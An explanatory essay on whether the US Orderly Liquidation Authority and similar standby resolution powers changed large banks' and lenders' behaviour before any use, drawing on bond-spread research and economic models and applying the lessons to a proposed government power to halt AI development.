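# Do standby resolution powers change how firms behave before a crisis? Evidence from large banks and its bearing on an AI halt power

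## What standby powers over failing banks are, and what they are meant to change

A standby power is a legal power that a legislature enacts in advance for officials to use only in a stated emergency. In 2010 the US Congress created one for failing financial companies, the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA), in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the 2008 financial crisis. The OLA lets the federal government take over a large financial company that is about to fail, keep its essential businesses running, sell or close the rest, and make its owners and lenders bear the losses. Without the OLA, such a company would normally go to a bankruptcy court. Resolution is regulators' term for handling a failing financial firm under special rules outside ordinary bankruptcy.

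Congress wanted officials to be able to close a very large financial firm without harming the wider economy. It also wanted these firms and their lenders to behave more carefully in good years, because they could no longer count on a rescue. Anyone who proposes giving a government standing authority to halt the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is also partly betting that a power can change conduct before anyone uses it. Banks have been subject to such a power for more than fifteen years.

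### Lehman Brothers and the rescues of 2008

When large financial firms began to fail in 2008, US officials could let them go bankrupt or save them with public money, and they mostly chose to save them. *The Orderly Liquidation Authority* (Massman, 2014) lists the main cases. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy the investment bank Bear Stearns. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and promised each up to $100 billion in capital. The insurer AIG got an $85 billion credit line, and support for it eventually grew to $182.3 billion.

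Citigroup, then the third-largest US bank, received a partial government guarantee on $306 billion of its assets. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the government never had to pay out on the guarantee and received stock and warrants in return for it. So a rescue need not cost the public money, but it still protects the firm's lenders from a loss they would otherwise have to fear.

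Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, got no such help and filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from collecting while a court decides who gets what. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) explains that this protection failed for Lehman because the law exempted derivatives and similar financial contracts. Lehman's trading partners could therefore cancel their contracts at once and sell the collateral they held, which destroyed value and spread the trouble. According to Massman, investors had also assumed that the government would stand behind a firm like Lehman, and when it did not, they panicked about the others. There is dispute about how much direct damage the bankruptcy did, but not about whether investors panicked.

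Officials said at the time that they lacked the legal tools for anything better, and this claim had some basis. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had decades of practice in closing banks over a weekend. But before 2010 it could do this only to the insured banks themselves, as the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority* notes. It had no authority over their parent companies, or over investment banks and insurers.

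### Why an expected rescue makes borrowing cheap

"Too big to fail" is the belief that a government will rescue a firm's creditors because the firm's failure would do too much damage. The belief is worth money to the firm even in years when nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of becoming insolvent in a given year, and its bondholders would then lose 60% of what they had lent. To break even, they need about 0.6% a year in extra interest, or 60 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Now suppose they see a 50% chance that the government would repay them in full. Their expected loss halves, and so does the extra interest they need:

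extra interest ≈ chance of insolvency × loss if insolvent × (1 − bailout probability)

The 30 basis points that the bank saves are its funding advantage, the amount by which expected government support lowers its borrowing cost. On $200 billion of debt that comes to $600 million a year. (Real bond prices also include compensation for bearing risk at all, which this sum leaves out.)

The same formula shows why an expected rescue gives a bank less reason to be cautious. If the bank doubles its chance of insolvency to 2%, bondholders who expect no rescue will charge it another 60 basis points, while bondholders who expect a bailout with 90% probability will charge it another 6. Lenders have little reason to watch a borrower whose failure would hardly hurt them, and the borrower can take larger gambles without paying much more to borrow. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more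 risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

A law that makes rescues less likely should therefore raise a big bank's borrowing costs and make them more sensitive to the risks the bank takes. Whether the bank then takes fewer risks depends on how much its managers care about the cost of borrowing.

Massman points out that this account of the crisis was one of several theories, and the one that most influenced the reform. If the panic of 2008 came instead from a general loss of faith in mortgage securities, an orderly way of closing any single firm would not have stopped it.

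### How the Orderly Liquidation Authority works

The fullest official description of the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) is the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024). OLA can apply to almost any US financial company except an insured bank, including bank holding companies, brokers, insurers, and other firms whose business is mainly financial. There is no advance list of covered firms. Officials decide case by case as a company nears failure, and bankruptcy remains the default. The FDIC has concentrated its planning on the eight US firms that regulators list as global systemically important banks, meaning they are large and connected enough that their failure could threaten the financial system.

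Several authorities have to agree before anyone can use the power, an arrangement known as the "three keys". The governing provision, the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, requires a written recommendation backed by two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board. (For a broker the securities regulator takes the FDIC's place, and for an insurer the head of the Federal Insurance Office does.) The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then make seven findings. The main ones are:

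- the company is "in default or in danger of default", which covers an actual or imminent bankruptcy filing, losses that will use up its capital, debts larger than its assets, or inability to pay its bills;
- its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability;
- no private buyer or investor can prevent the default;
- a takeover under OLA would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account, among other things, whether it would encourage excessive risk-taking.

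If the company's directors consent, the FDIC takes over. If they object, the Secretary petitions a federal court in Washington, which has 24 hours to rule. The court may review only whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the firm was failing and that it was a financial company. It does not review the Secretary's judgment about financial stability.

Once in charge, the FDIC expects to follow a strategy called single point of entry. It seizes only the parent holding company, ideally on a Friday evening after markets close. It then moves the parent's assets, including its ownership of the bank, the brokerage and the other operating businesses, to a temporary "bridge" company. The businesses open on Monday as usual. The parent's shares and most of its unsecured debt stay behind with the old firm in receivership. OLA also covers the contracts that did so much harm in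 Lehman's case. Trading partners may not cancel them because of the failure, provided that the bridge company takes them over within one business day.

Shareholders lose first, then unsecured creditors. If a parent company has $100 billion of shareholders' equity and $120 billion of long-term debt, and its businesses lose $150 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bondholders absorb the other $50 billion. For their remaining $70 billion, the bondholders receive new shares and bonds in the company that emerges. The FDIC expects this process to take at least nine months. Federal Reserve rules require the largest banks to keep a minimum amount of such long-term debt outstanding so that bondholders can absorb losses that exceed the shareholders' equity.

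The bridge company may still need cash in its first days, when private lenders are nervous. The FDIC can borrow it from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund. The initial limit is 10% of the failed firm's total assets, so a firm with $2 trillion in assets could get $200 billion. To borrow more than that, or for longer than 30 days, the FDIC needs a repayment plan that the Treasury has approved, and the limit becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The government adds a surcharge to the interest rate and is repaid before all private creditors. If the firm's assets still fall short, the FDIC must recover the rest through a levy on other large financial companies. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on taxpayer funding* requires that every company that enters the process be liquidated and that taxpayers bear no losses.

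Board members lose their seats, and the FDIC must remove managers who were responsible for the failure. It can also claw back pay from senior executives who were substantially responsible. Any pay the firm still owes its top executives ranks behind every claim except the shareholders'.

Some doubt that the losses would fall where the law puts them. In *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, Wilmarth argues that the parent's shareholders and bondholders could not supply the resources needed, and that the plan could still lead to taxpayer-subsidized bailouts. Massman also sees new moral hazard in the Treasury loans, though she thinks OLA removes many of the old problems. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a rescue. Single point of entry is meant to protect the operating businesses' lenders, as a bailout would, but not the parent's lenders.

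### Insured banks and living wills

When a bank that takes insured deposits fails, the FDIC closes it under a much older law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, not OLA, even if the bank's parent company is eligible for OLA. The older law normally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. Under the law's systemic risk exception, which requires approvals much like the three keys, the FDIC can give extra help, including to creditors whom the insurance does not cover. Citigroup's guarantee in 2008 relied on this exception.

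In most regional banking groups, the insured bank is nearly the whole business, and the FDIC expects to use the older law for the bank and bankruptcy for the parent. What happens to such a bank's depositors is therefore not a direct test of OLA, although investors may well learn something from it about how officials behave under pressure.

Dodd-Frank also requires the largest financial companies to file living wills, plans that show how each could go through bankruptcy without serious harm to the financial system. Unlike OLA, living wills are in constant use. Regulators review each plan, send back criticisms, and can order a company to hold more capital or sell businesses if it does not fix the faults. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) that regulators found 58 shortcomings in the first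 plans they assessed from the eight biggest US banks, and four in the 2023 plans. The pressure may now be easing. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* that the FDIC moved in June 2026 to reduce planning requirements for big banks. If large banks became safer after 2010, living wills are a rival explanation to OLA.

### An unused power

No one had used OLA by April 2024, when the FDIC described its Title II tool kit as "unused". GAO's July 2025 review mentions no use either, and confirms that officials did not use OLA when three sizeable regional banks failed in 2023. The review also confirms that Congress had made no substantive change to OLA since 2020.

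So nobody knows whether OLA would work in a crisis. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, said in a speech that until the agency successfully resolves one of the giant US banks, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The FDIC's preparations were also incomplete. By March 2025, according to GAO, the agency had fully carried out seven of the 17 recommendations its inspector general made in 2023 for strengthening its ability to use OLA.

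Whether OLA changes what banks and their lenders do before a crisis is a separate question, and it is the one that bears on AI. Congress intended OLA to have this effect. The law names minimizing moral hazard as part of OLA's purpose and requires GAO to report, after any use, on the likely effect on financial companies' incentives and conduct. Lenders will respond only to a power they expect officials to use, but they can expect this even if officials have never used it. Researchers can use sixteen years of bond prices and banks' financial accounts to check whether lenders did.

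### A halt power over AI

A halt power is a government's legal power to order an AI developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model. If a legislature enacts a halt power in advance, to be used only when officials find a serious danger, it is a standby power like OLA. The law would be in force for years before any emergency, and developers would know about it, but most discussion of such a power concerns whether officials would see the danger in time and whether the order would work.

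A halt power might make AI developers more careful. The deterrence prediction is that a developer that could lose its most valuable product to a government order will test more and avoid the riskiest projects so that it never receives one. The equivalent prediction in banking is that a big bank will have to pay more to borrow once a rescue looks unlikely, and will cut its risks to bring that cost down.

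Developers that see the law coming might instead rush to train or release their strongest models before it takes effect, or before the agency in charge has the staff and the will to act. Economists call a change in behavior ahead of a rule an anticipation effect, and this one would make the period before the law more dangerous.

Developers might also change little, either because they doubt that any government would stop a leading company or because the profits are near and a halt order seems remote. These outcomes can follow one another in the same industry. Developers could rush ahead while the law is still a bill, be deterred for a few years after it passes, and then stop taking it into account if officials don't use it when there is an obvious occasion to.

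## Why a power that has never been used could change behavior

Lenders price a bank's debt based on what they expect officials to do in a crisis, and officials' earlier promises are a poor guide to that. A government may sincerely intend to let creditors take their losses, then prefer a rescue when a large bank is about to fail. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. A standby power can change conduct before anyone uses it only if it eases this problem.

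### Promises that a crisis undoes

The classic account, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but dams and levees would be worth their cost once houses were standing. People would live elsewhere if they were sure the government would never build the dams. But they know the government will want to protect any houses on the plain, so they build there anyway, and the army engineers then build the dams. A law against building houses on the plain would prevent this, but people would not believe a promise not to build dams.

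The argument also has a mathematical form. Let x be what people do before the crisis and g what the government does during it. The best plan for g satisfies

direct effect of g on welfare + (effect of expecting g on x) × (effect of x on welfare) = 0

By the time officials have to act, x is already fixed, so they set the direct effect to zero and ignore the rest. Everyone can foresee this. Kydland and Prescott stress that such officials may correctly weigh all the future consequences of their decision, so they are not short-sighted. But nothing makes them count the decision's effect on choices that people made earlier, based on guesses about what officials would do.

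Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Kydland and Prescott point out that society would gain from letting anyone copy a new product once it has been invented, yet few people would seriously propose withholding patents for that reason. One difference may be that inventors apply for patents all the time, so a government that broke its promise would soon see fewer inventions, whereas giant banks rarely fail and each failure can look like an exception.

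*A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts* (Chari and Kehoe, 2016) applies the argument to banks. By the time a crisis arrives, banks have already taken their risks and managers have already chosen how careful to be, so a rescue seems to avoid the cost of bankruptcy without distorting anything. But the expectation of a rescue had already led firms to take on too much debt. Chari and Kehoe think no statute can prevent this, because a government facing widespread bankruptcies will find a way to rescue firms regardless of the law. This is an assumption of their analysis, and officials did let at least one large firm, Lehman Brothers, fail.

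A government with a halt power over AI would be similarly tempted not to use it. By the time it had to decide, the developer would have spent its money and customers might depend on the model, so an order to stop would do immediate, visible damage.

### Making refusal cheaper

Officials who always do what looks best at the time will refuse a rescue only if refusing looks better. Suppose they expect a bailout to cost the country $100 billion, including the cost of the recklessness it would encourage later, and a Lehman-style bankruptcy to cost $400 billion. Nobody will believe a promise to choose the bankruptcy. If a new procedure lets them close the firm at a cost of $70 billion, they no longer need to promise anything, because closing it is the least costly option. If lenders think the procedure is equally likely to work or to fail and cost $400 billion, they will put the probability of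 a bailout at about 50%.

DeYoung, Kowalik and Reidhill (2013), in *A theory of failed bank resolution*, model bank resolution as a repeated game between a government authority that handles failed banks and a banking industry that maximizes profit. The authority bails out complex banks partly because it lacks the technical means to close them and partly because of political pressure. They conclude that future bailouts are inevitable unless those means improve. In their model, banks might also choose to be complex because a bank that is hard to close is more likely to be rescued. A resolution power therefore has to keep pace with the complexity of the firms it covers, which is one reason for requiring living wills.

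Congress meant OLA to provide such means. But OLA does nothing about political pressure, and DeYoung and colleagues warn that a reform like Dodd-Frank can be only as effective as the regulators who carry it out.

### What lenders charge

*Resolution threats and bank discipline* (Ignatowski and Korte, 2014) describes two ways a believable threat of resolution could make banks more careful. Creditors who no longer expect a rescue have more reason to watch the bank and charge it more for taking risks. Shareholders and managers also have more reason to avoid failure when they expect to lose their money or their jobs if the bank fails.

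The effect on creditors is easier to calculate. With p for the yearly chance of default, b for the bailout probability and L for the share that lenders lose without a rescue, the bank's extra interest, or spread, is again roughly

annual spread ≈ p(1 − b)L

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, use this relation to estimate bailout probabilities from market prices. Take a bank with p = 1% and L = 60%. If lenders put b at 0.6, the spread is 1% × 0.4 × 60%, or 24 basis points. If a new law persuades them that b is only 0.2, the spread is 1% × 0.8 × 60%, or 48 basis points. The bank is no riskier than before, but it pays twice as much for the risk it has. (The two values of b are only illustrations. The published estimates, which the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarizes, are higher both before and after the 2008 crisis.)

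How careful a bank is depends on how much its interest bill grows when it takes another risk, not just on the size of the bill. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of debt and is considering a line of business that would earn an extra $350 million a year but raise its chance of default from 1% to 1.5%. If b is 0.6, lenders will add 12 basis points, or $240 million a year, and the business is worth entering. If b is 0.2, they will add 24 basis points, or $480 million a year, which is more than the business would earn.

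Lenders can charge a bank more for taking risks only if they can see those risks, and only when the bank's debts come up for renewal. A bank that has just sold ten-year bonds can take more risk the next day without paying more on those bonds. Fully insured depositors have no reason to charge for risk.

A law can also change a bank's behavior and leave its spread unchanged. If the bank responds to its higher costs by halving its chance of default to 0.5%, its spread falls back to 24 basis points, and someone who looked only at the spread would conclude that the law had no effect. A useful test therefore has to compare borrowing costs at the same level of risk.

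Lenders can also lower their estimate of b for reasons unrelated to a statute. In *Still Too Big to Fail?*, Duffie (2020) thinks that bank creditors took seriously both the government's decision to let Lehman fail and the new methods for imposing losses on them. Either could have raised spreads on its own.

Expected rescues also affect which banks grow. If lenders think officials will save only banks above a certain size, a bank has reason to make risky loans quickly to reach that size. Meehl modeled this race to compare bailouts with a regime in which creditors bear the losses. The concentration of lending in the banks with the lowest expected default rates reached 48% of a baseline value with bailouts and 92% when creditors bore the losses, mainly because fewer risky banks were then racing to grow. These results come from a model, but they suggest that studies of banks that are already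 very large could miss part of the effect.

### What owners and managers stand to lose

The threat of resolution may not be entirely new to shareholders. Duffie notes that shareholders generally lost everything in bailouts, while creditors were repaid in full. Replacing bailouts with resolution changes little for owners who would have lost everything either way. It matters more to owners and managers who could have hoped for a rescue on easier terms.

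*Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022) models when a threat of this kind succeeds. The model is closer to European and British practice than to OLA, because officials can step in while a weak bank is still open and solvent. They first tell the bank to raise more capital. If its owners refuse, officials can take control and force new capital in, or they can hold off and hope the bank recovers, which regulators call forbearance.

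Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank will end up $10 billion short. If the owners put in $10 billion now, they get it back 90% of the time, and the rest of the time it goes to creditors or the deposit insurer. The expected cost to them is $1 billion. If they refuse and officials step in, they bear that same cost and also lose control of the bank, which is worth, say, another $3 billion to them. Writing c for the cost of raising capital and D for the value of control, owners will comply if

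probability of intervention > c / (c + D)

With these numbers, they comply once they see a better than 25% chance of a takeover. If control were worth only $250 million to them, the chance would have to exceed 80%. The more they would lose in a takeover, the less likely it has to be to change their behavior. An AI developer deciding whether to pay for more safety testing could weigh that expense against the likelihood and cost of a halt order in the same way.

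If officials could bind themselves to take over every bank that refused to raise the capital, every bank would raise it and officials would never take over anything. A power can therefore have its full effect without ever being used. Martynova and colleagues also find that officials who dislike intervening can end up doing it more often than tougher ones, because more banks refuse, betting that officials won't act. We can therefore learn little about how well a power deters from how often a government has used it, and more from whether weak banks strengthened themselves.

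They cite a supporting example from 2009. After the largest US banks were tested against a deep recession, the Treasury offered capital to any that fell short, on deliberately harsh terms: a 9% dividend, limits on executive pay and no dividends on the bank's other shares. These terms encouraged weak banks to raise money from private investors instead.

A harsh penalty discourages owners from letting their bank drift toward the trigger, but it can make them more reckless once the bank is close to it. For example, a bank might have $2 billion of its owners' money left and a bet available that is equally likely to gain $10 billion or lose $14 billion. On average the bet loses $2 billion. But the owners cannot lose more than they have, so for them it is an even chance of $12 billion or nothing. That is worth $6 billion on average, more than the $2 billion they hold. If they expect officials to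 seize the bank next month, they will be left with nothing unless they bet, which makes the bet even more attractive.

The remedy is to act while owners still have something to protect, which is hard in practice. Martynova and colleagues note that the Belgian bank Dexia reported a capital ratio above 10% in July 2011, three months before it collapsed. In the 1980s, US authorities made the damage worse by delaying action on failing savings and loan associations. OLA is only for companies that are failing or close to it, so catching weak banks early is mostly left to ordinary supervision.

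### Banks that fail together

The argument so far concerns one bank in trouble at a time. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, show that officials choose differently when many banks fail at once. A healthy rival can buy a single failed bank, but if most banks fail, the survivors do not have enough cash to buy the rest. In *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007), prices then fall so far that the assets start to go to buyers who cannot manage them well, and rescuing some or all of the failed banks becomes the better choice.

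Banks that expect a rescue if they fail together have a reason to take the same risks as each other. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, this incentive is stronger for small banks, which could not expect a rescue if they failed alone. Banks also have a reason to take different risks, because a bank that survives while its rival fails may get to buy the rival cheaply. Which incentive prevails depends on whether a rescue in a joint failure is worth more than that purchase. A resolution power that officials could use on several banks at once would make the rescue less likely and give banks more reason to take different risks.

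Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result in a different way. Some of the strongest crisis measures, such as cutting interest rates, help every borrower in the economy and cost the same whether two banks need help or twenty. If that cost is $50 billion and each saved bank is worth $10 billion to the country, officials will act when more than five banks are in trouble. A bank that relies on risky short-term borrowing is therefore safer when many other banks do the same. A cautious bank earns less than its competitors in good years and gets little in return. Farhi and Tirole quote the head of Citigroup, who said in the summer of 2007 that while the music is playing, "you have to get up and dance."

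This seriously limits OLA, because officials apply it firm by firm, whereas a general cut in interest rates can rescue the whole industry without any firm entering resolution. In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking up the largest banks would not help either, since twenty small banks with the same exposure create the same problem as two big ones.

Martynova and colleagues find that weak banks' decisions to raise capital can make another weak bank either less or more likely to do the same. When most weak banks have raised capital, officials can tolerate the few that have not, so each bank is tempted to wait for the others. But if intervention gets steeply more expensive with each additional bank, the threat weakens as more banks refuse, and they may all stay weak together. Martynova and colleagues call this outcome "too many to resolve". For an AI halt power, the equivalent would be several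 leading developers taking the same risk at the same time, which could leave a government reluctant to stop any of them.

### Early runs and favored creditors

Lenders who expect losses can withdraw their money instead of charging more. If overnight lenders believe that officials are about to impose losses, they will leave at the first bad news, and a bank that might have recovered will fail. Officials who fear such a run may hesitate to act, which makes the threat less believable. Beck, Radev and Schnabel, in *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk*, found a pattern consistent with this worry in 22 countries. In countries with more comprehensive resolution rules, a market measure of banks' contribution to systemic risk rose more after bad shocks such as Lehman's failure and fell more after good news. They did not observe runs directly, so the result shows only that such rules may amplify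 shocks.

The single-point-of-entry strategy should limit such runs because losses would fall on the parent company's bondholders, who cannot demand early repayment. The lenders who could run mostly deal with the operating businesses, which the strategy protects, but that protection also gives them little reason to monitor the bank.

Lacker (2013), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, based an objection on this point in testimony to a House subcommittee. The law gives the FDIC wide discretion to treat similar creditors differently and lets it borrow from the Treasury to pay some of them. Short-term lenders may therefore expect to be among those favored. They will then keep lending to fragile banks at low rates, and in a crisis officials will feel forced to pay them, because disappointing them would cause the panic that OLA is supposed to prevent. Lenders' hope of rescue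 and officials' fear of refusing it would reinforce each other, as they did before 2008.

In terms of the formula, Lacker's point is that b can differ from one lender to the next. Suppose holders of long-term bonds put it at 0.2 and overnight lenders at 0.9. With p = 1% and L = 60%, the bonds cost the bank 48 basis points and the overnight loans 6. The bank has every reason to borrow overnight, which makes it easier to topple. (This assumes that the two kinds of lender would lose the same share without a rescue.)

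Lacker also cited a Richmond Fed estimate that 57% of the financial sector's liabilities had explicit or implied government protection at the end of 2011, up from about 45% in 1999. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bank's researchers inferred protection from past government actions, not from prices, and their narrower definition gave 37%. But they counted large banks' short-term debts as protected partly because OLA lets the FDIC favor such creditors, though they acknowledged that OLA might make rescues of the largest banks less likely.

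Lacker wanted to improve the bankruptcy code, use living wills to make large firms fit for it, and eventually wind OLA down. The difficulty is that bankruptcy is slow. As Money and Banking's *Ending Too Big to Fail* points out, a run can turn into a panic almost at once, while senior Lehman bondholders had recovered only about 42 cents on the dollar after more than eight years. If officials have only a slow and frightening procedure, they will be tempted to avoid it, and lenders will know that. By Chari and Kehoe's reasoning, repealing OLA would remove the less damaging way to refuse a rescue, and officials would still be tempted to grant one. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in the published version of *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, conclude from prices that creditors of the largest US banks now appear to expect much bigger losses than before the crisis. That is evidence against the claim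 that nothing changed, but it does not rule out special treatment for the shortest-term lenders.

### Limits that apply all the time

Chari and Kehoe share Lacker's unease about discretion, though they think a resolution power is better than bailouts alone. By their analysis it can spare taxpayers and stop firms from gambling at other people's expense. It does not stop the industry as a whole from growing too large. Each bank ignores its own small contribution to the size of the next crisis, and the larger the crisis, the more debt officials will have to cancel. Canceling debt helps whoever still owns and runs the firm, so insiders become less careful. (OLA should limit that benefit, since it wipes out shareholders first and removes the managers responsible, provided that officials apply it as written.)

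Chari and Kehoe would therefore cap banks' debt relative to their equity and tax their size, so that officials are never tempted to rescue them in a crisis. Farhi and Tirole likewise favor a limit on short-term debt, or a requirement that banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets. If such rules are costly to enforce, Farhi and Tirole would apply them only to the institutions that officials would be most tempted to save. Both proposals resemble the law against building on the flood plain, because they restrict what firms do beforehand and depend less on what officials are willing to do later. The equivalent for AI would be permanent limits on how developers train and release models, with or without a halt power in reserve.

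## What bond and credit-default-swap prices show about bailout expectations

Before 2008 the largest US banks could borrow for a year at only about 10 basis points above the risk-free rate, even though they were extremely indebted. Duffie points out that their spreads never returned to that level after the crisis, although by then the banks had much more capital. The price of credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, was also higher after the crisis. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest US banks, puts the yearly cost of insuring their debt at about 0.25% of the amount insured in 2007 and about 1% in 2022. Over roughly that period their combined capital more than tripled, to $997 billion.

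Lenders who charge a safer bank more presumably expect to lose more if it fails, most likely because they are less confident of a government rescue. Several researchers now interpret bond and credit-default-swap prices this way. They disagree about when and how far expectations of a rescue fell, and some economists suspect that the banks are less safe than they look.

### Separating the risk of failure from the chance of rescue

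A higher spread could mean that lenders think failure is more likely or that they think a rescue is less likely. In their 2025 paper, Berndt and colleagues separate these explanations by measuring the risk of failure independently. They studied Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Their data run from 2001 to 2022, according to the Australian National University, where two of the three researchers work.

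They measure the risk of failure by distance to default, which is the number of standard deviations between the value of a firm's assets and the lower value at which it would default. For example, a bank with assets worth $1,000 billion might default if they fell to $940 billion. If their value typically moves by 3%, or $30 billion, a year, the bank is about two standard deviations from default.

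Two firms at the same distance from default should be about equally likely to default, so lenders should charge them about the same unless they expect a rescue of only one. In an early version of their work, presented in 2019, Berndt and colleagues assumed that nobody expects the government to rescue ordinary companies. If spreads at a given distance rose by the same proportion for banks and ordinary companies, they attributed the rise to investors wanting more compensation for default risk in general. They attributed only the extra rise at big banks to a lower bailout probability.

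Nobody can observe the value of a bank's assets directly. Researchers infer it from the balance sheet and the share price, but the share price includes the benefit of borrowing cheaply. A bank that lenders expect the government to save therefore looks further from default than it is. To correct for this, Berndt and colleagues model the whole bank. In their model, the owners let the bank default when its assets fall to a certain level. The government then either takes all the shares and injects enough capital to bring the bonds back to face value, or leaves the bondholders to their losses. Berndt and colleagues estimate the value of this possible support and subtract it from the bank's apparent strength. Duffie reports that, in a 2020 version of the estimates, the subsidy from expected government support made up about 31% of the banks' stock market value before the crisis.

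According to the American Economic Association's summary of the published results, prices before the crisis implied that lenders saw only about a 5% chance that the government would let one of these banks fail without a rescue. Afterwards that chance rose to around 10%, and eventually to as much as 20%. The implied probability of a bailout still averages about 87%.

The paper's best-known figure, "roughly 170 percent higher" wholesale funding costs, expresses the same change as a price. Wholesale funding is money that a bank borrows from investors and other institutions rather than from insured depositors. The 170% makes sense only as a rise in the premium for credit risk, not in the whole interest rate, and it compares banks with the same risk of insolvency. A bank that used to pay a premium of 20 basis points for a given risk would now pay about 54. The probabilities imply a similar increase,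 since lenders' expected loss rises by 160% if the chance of no rescue goes from 5% to 13%.

This change is proportionally large, but it adds only a few basis points to a bank's borrowing costs when the bank takes more risk. If lenders would lose 60% without a rescue, a bank that doubled its chance of default from 1% to 2% would once have paid another 3 basis points. It would now pay about 8 more, or 60 more if there were no prospect of a rescue.

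The proportional change is also the firmer result. In 2019 Berndt and colleagues could not estimate the bailout probability both before and after the crisis, because so few giant banks have failed that nobody knows how much their lenders would lose. They had to assume the later figure and work out the earlier one. If the bailout probability was 20% after the crisis, it had been 63% before. If it was zero afterwards, it had been 49%, and if it was 30%, it had been 67%. In each case the chance of no rescue roughly doubled. The published paper also finds that it more than doubled, but starting from 5% and not from 37% or 51%. So a reader of the early version might have concluded that lenders had mostly stopped believing in rescues, while the published version implies that they mostly still believe. (All these probabilities come from prices, which include compensation for bearing risk, so they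 are not quite what an investor would say if asked for a forecast.)

### How a few more years of data reversed a finding

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton first found that Dodd-Frank had made no difference and later found that it might have. The first version of their paper, *The End of Market Discipline?* (2014), used US bonds traded between 1990 and 2012 to test whether a firm's spread rises when the firm gets riskier, and whether it rises less for the largest firms, defined as the top tenth of financial firms by assets. Riskier firms generally paid higher spreads, but risk made little difference to what the largest firms paid. They estimated that the expectation of support saved the largest firms about 30 basis points a year on average, or $30 billion a year in total, and more than $150 billion in 2009.

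Large firms in any industry may borrow more cheaply because they are more diversified or their bonds are easier to sell. To allow for this, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in a revised version of their paper, compared financial firms with companies in other industries. Moving one standard deviation further from default lowered spreads by 105 basis points for medium-sized financial firms but only 21 for the largest. In other industries the effect differed little by size, at 56 basis points for medium-sized companies and 49 for large ones. They also used ratings from the agency Fitch, which grades banks both with and without outside support. Spreads followed the ratings that assumed support, not those that excluded it.

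They then looked for the effect of Dodd-Frank itself by comparing spreads around June 29, 2010, when House and Senate negotiators agreed on the bill, and around July 21, when it became law. They found no significant change in what investors expected for the largest firms, using either a ten-day or a twelve-month window.

In a second test, Acharya and colleagues compared bonds that the FDIC had guaranteed during the crisis with unguaranteed bonds from the same sixteen firms. If investors had stopped expecting rescues, the guarantee should have become more valuable and the unguaranteed bonds more sensitive to risk. Instead, the guarantee became less valuable and the unguaranteed bonds less sensitive to risk. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of large and small firms, because the panic was also fading in 2010, and a guarantee is worth less when failure seems unlikely.

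Anginer (2014) suggested in Senate testimony that investors might have been unmoved because the Federal Reserve could still lend to a whole group of firms to help one of them. Congress could also amend or repeal the law, or let regulators interpret it in creditors' favor.

The later version, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022), extends the data to 2020 and covers 399 financial firms and 1,778 others. The earlier result held up to 2011, when a 10% increase in risk raised spreads by 4.6% for financial firms on average but by only 0.85% for the largest. From 2012 to 2020 the difference disappeared, and the largest firms' spreads were as sensitive to risk as other firms' or slightly more so, depending on the risk measure. Large financial firms also no longer differed from large companies in other industries, and the result was the same for the ten biggest financial firms alone.

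The first version had at most two and a half years of prices from after the law was passed, and throughout that time investors had little idea how OLA would work in practice. The FDIC set out its single-point-of-entry strategy only in 2013, and regulators put the rest of Dodd-Frank into effect in stages. The earlier tests measured whether investors changed their minds when the law passed, while the later one compares the nine years after 2011 with the 22 years before. Both results can be right if the statute alone persuaded few lenders and the later rules and loss-absorbing debt persuaded more. But the nine-year window also includes other changes that affected banks. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules may have reduced large firms' earnings and changed their business, which could have affected the result.

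The main test measures spreads in percentages, so it could miss an expected rescue that reduced every spread by the same proportion. If risk rises by 10%, an unprotected bank's spread might go from 60 basis points to 66 and a protected bank's from 8 to 8.8, both increases of 10%. Another test by Acharya and colleagues avoids this problem. When a firm is in danger, its bonds and shares tend to rise and fall together, unless bondholders expect the government to protect them. Before 2012 this link was weaker for large financial firms, and afterwards there was no significant difference.

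This is hard to reconcile with a bailout probability of 87%. If lenders were that confident of a rescue, the biggest firms' bonds should still respond much less to bad news than other firms' bonds do. Perhaps the test is too imprecise to detect the difference in calm years, when few firms come near default, or perhaps the 87% is too high.

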